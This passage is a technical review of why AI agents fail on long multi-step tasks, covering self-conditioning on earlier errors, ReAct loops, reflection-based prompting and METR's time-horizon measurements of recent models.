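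The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that mistakes are independent. But mistakes cluster, because an agent that misreads its instructions will go wrong wherever they matter, and some tasks need an ability that the agent lacks. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Much of this agent's failure therefore came from the particular task rather than from bad luck spread over many steps.

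Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed with length among tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, although it rose steadily outside that range. Human time is only a rough guide to how many steps an agent takes, since agents often write in one go what a person would build up gradually.

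### Carrying out a plan the model already has

An agent can fail a long task because its plan is bad or because it carries out a good plan badly. To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct answers after those two words are 12 and −18.

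They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its 100 runs by turn 15. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly if it got about 95% of turns right. Qwen3-32B did better than that on the first turn, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

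Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They had more trouble keeping a running total, and the most trouble when they also had to look up the numbers. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

### Imitating earlier mistakes

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the model's tendency to continue whatever pattern its context contains, which also lets it learn from examples.

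Larger models solved the problem of length but not the problem of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to it.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early, because it had no earlier mistakes of its own to imitate. It matters after that mistake, when an agent on a real task might still recover, because a model that imitates its errors is likely to make more of them while it still needs to repair the first.

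The experiment also left out feedback on errors, the part of the loop that should help most. Each turn provided a new word but didn't show whether the previous total was right, whereas a coding agent can check its work by running tests. The results therefore show how errors spread when observations don't reveal them.

### The effect of thinking

Prompting models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning, but using models trained to reason did. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Findings about prompted ReAct agents getting stuck in their own errors may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

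Training may not be the whole explanation. The reasoning models' earlier thoughts were deleted after each turn, while the prompted models kept theirs because they stopped reasoning without them. Sinha and colleagues think either the training or the deletion could have protected the reasoning models. They also noticed that these models' thoughts did not refer to earlier answers. If the models recalculated the total from the list of words each time, an earlier mistake could not affect the result.

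An agent partway through a real project usually can't start again at every step. MiniMax's M2 also performed worse without its earlier reasoning, so developers may face a trade-off between keeping an agent's reasoning and shielding it from its old mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also supplied many words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. Reasoning models from 2025 did far better:

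| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps under the compounding formula. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning, because Gemma3-12B improved only slightly when it used the same number of tokens on separate short answers and took a majority vote. But the models in the table did all their reasoning in one turn, without any observations along the way, so their scores are evidence that long reasoning helps but don't show whether placing it between actions does.

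### Loops and failed recoveries

Repeated mistakes are also common on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts at three benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier error. They estimate that agents did so in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. The labels are subjective, and an agent may repeat an error because it has no better idea rather than because it is copying its history.

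Kim and colleagues describe one such loop in ALFWorld, where a ReAct agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then decided to search the same cabinet for the bar. It had already seen that the bar wasn't there, but its thought did not use that observation. It kept returning to the cabinet until it failed. The original ReAct agents got stuck in similar loops in 2022.

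How often agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on the set-up. In Wang and colleagues' database task, the greedy agent recovered only 5.4% of the time. An agent with that recovery rate and a 1% chance of a mistake at each step would complete 100 steps 39% of the time, barely more often than one that never recovered. Gemini-3-Flash repeated failed searches much less often once it had to write a full plan.

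A misleading search result gives the agent no warning, unlike a failed search, which produces one such as an error message. An agent can also fail to use even a clear correction, as when Qwen3-8B acted on outdated notes about locked files. Observations can correct a mistake only if the agent connects them with its earlier assumptions.

Telling models to check their work did not work well as a fix for errors in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify their last answer before each new word and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

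Removing old turns from the context worked better. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it could see fewer of its previous turns. This suits a running total because the latest answer summarizes everything before it. A customer-service agent that could no longer see the customer's first message might repeat fewer errors but still do the wrong thing.

### Restating the goal and the current state

ReflAct, a method from Kim and colleagues, keeps the history but has the agent compare its current state with its goal before every action. In one example, a ReAct agent finds a spray bottle and writes that it needs to take it next. The ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to placing one on the toilet. With this kind of reflection, the agent in the soap task searched elsewhere and succeeded.

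Reflection beat ReAct with all four models on ALFWorld. The researchers also tested reflection on ScienceWorld and the classic text adventures in Jericho. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, reflection | Jericho, ReAct | Jericho, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 57.8 | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0 | 37.0 | 15 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.1 | 58.8 | 10 | 20 |
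| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 33.2 | 0 | 10 |

Reflection never scored lower than ReAct, but its gains on ScienceWorld were modest. The Jericho scores are all multiples of five, which suggests a test set of about 20 games, so GPT-4o's 15-point gain may amount to only three games.

The content of the reflection made a large difference on ALFWorld. With Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct succeeded 29.1% of the time. Agents that stated only their current state succeeded 28.4% of the time, those that stated only the goal 20.9%, and those that stated both 29.9%. Adding reasoning about the next action to the state and goal raised success to 39.6%, while reflection reached 60.5%. The gap between these last two results is more than three standard errors, so the benefit seems to come from relating the state to the goal and not just from repeating them.

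These scores don't separate mistakes that reflection prevented from those it helped repair. The models were also not trained to reason at length, and a current reasoning model may make the comparison without being told to.

### How long a task agents can complete in late 2026

METR summarizes an agent's performance with a "time horizon". It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the human time, t:

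ln[P / (1 − P)] = a − b ln t.

The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

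If the working week is a 50% horizon, METR's best-known measure, the agent would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. As an illustration, if the risk of failure were constant per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean about 13 hours at 80% reliability and 35 minutes at 99%. In practice, failures cluster by task. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

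The horizons are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

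Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes for Google.

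The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

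For its update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is difficult to score. The ReAct loop may also help less, because an agent gets no signal that its research idea is dull comparable to the failed test that shows a coding agent its mistake.

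Some failures on long tasks come from errors of judgement rather than an accumulation of small mistakes. An agent that pursues the wrong measure of success can carry out every later step correctly and still fail. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on the research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

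### Why these totals don't isolate the interleaving

METR chooses the agent software, or harness, for each model after some trial runs. The options include a ReAct agent, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but two horizons can then differ because of the harness as well as the model. Newer models are also trained differently, and METR doesn't run a matching agent without thoughts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists how to divide credit between the model and its harness as an unsolved measurement problem.

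*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model without written reasoning, which is the closest thing to testing a ReAct agent without thoughts. The model's 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about a working week in METR's tests with written reasoning. The two tests used different tasks, so the ratio between these figures doesn't measure the value of reasoning. Removing all written reasoning also can't show whether the reasoning has to come between actions.
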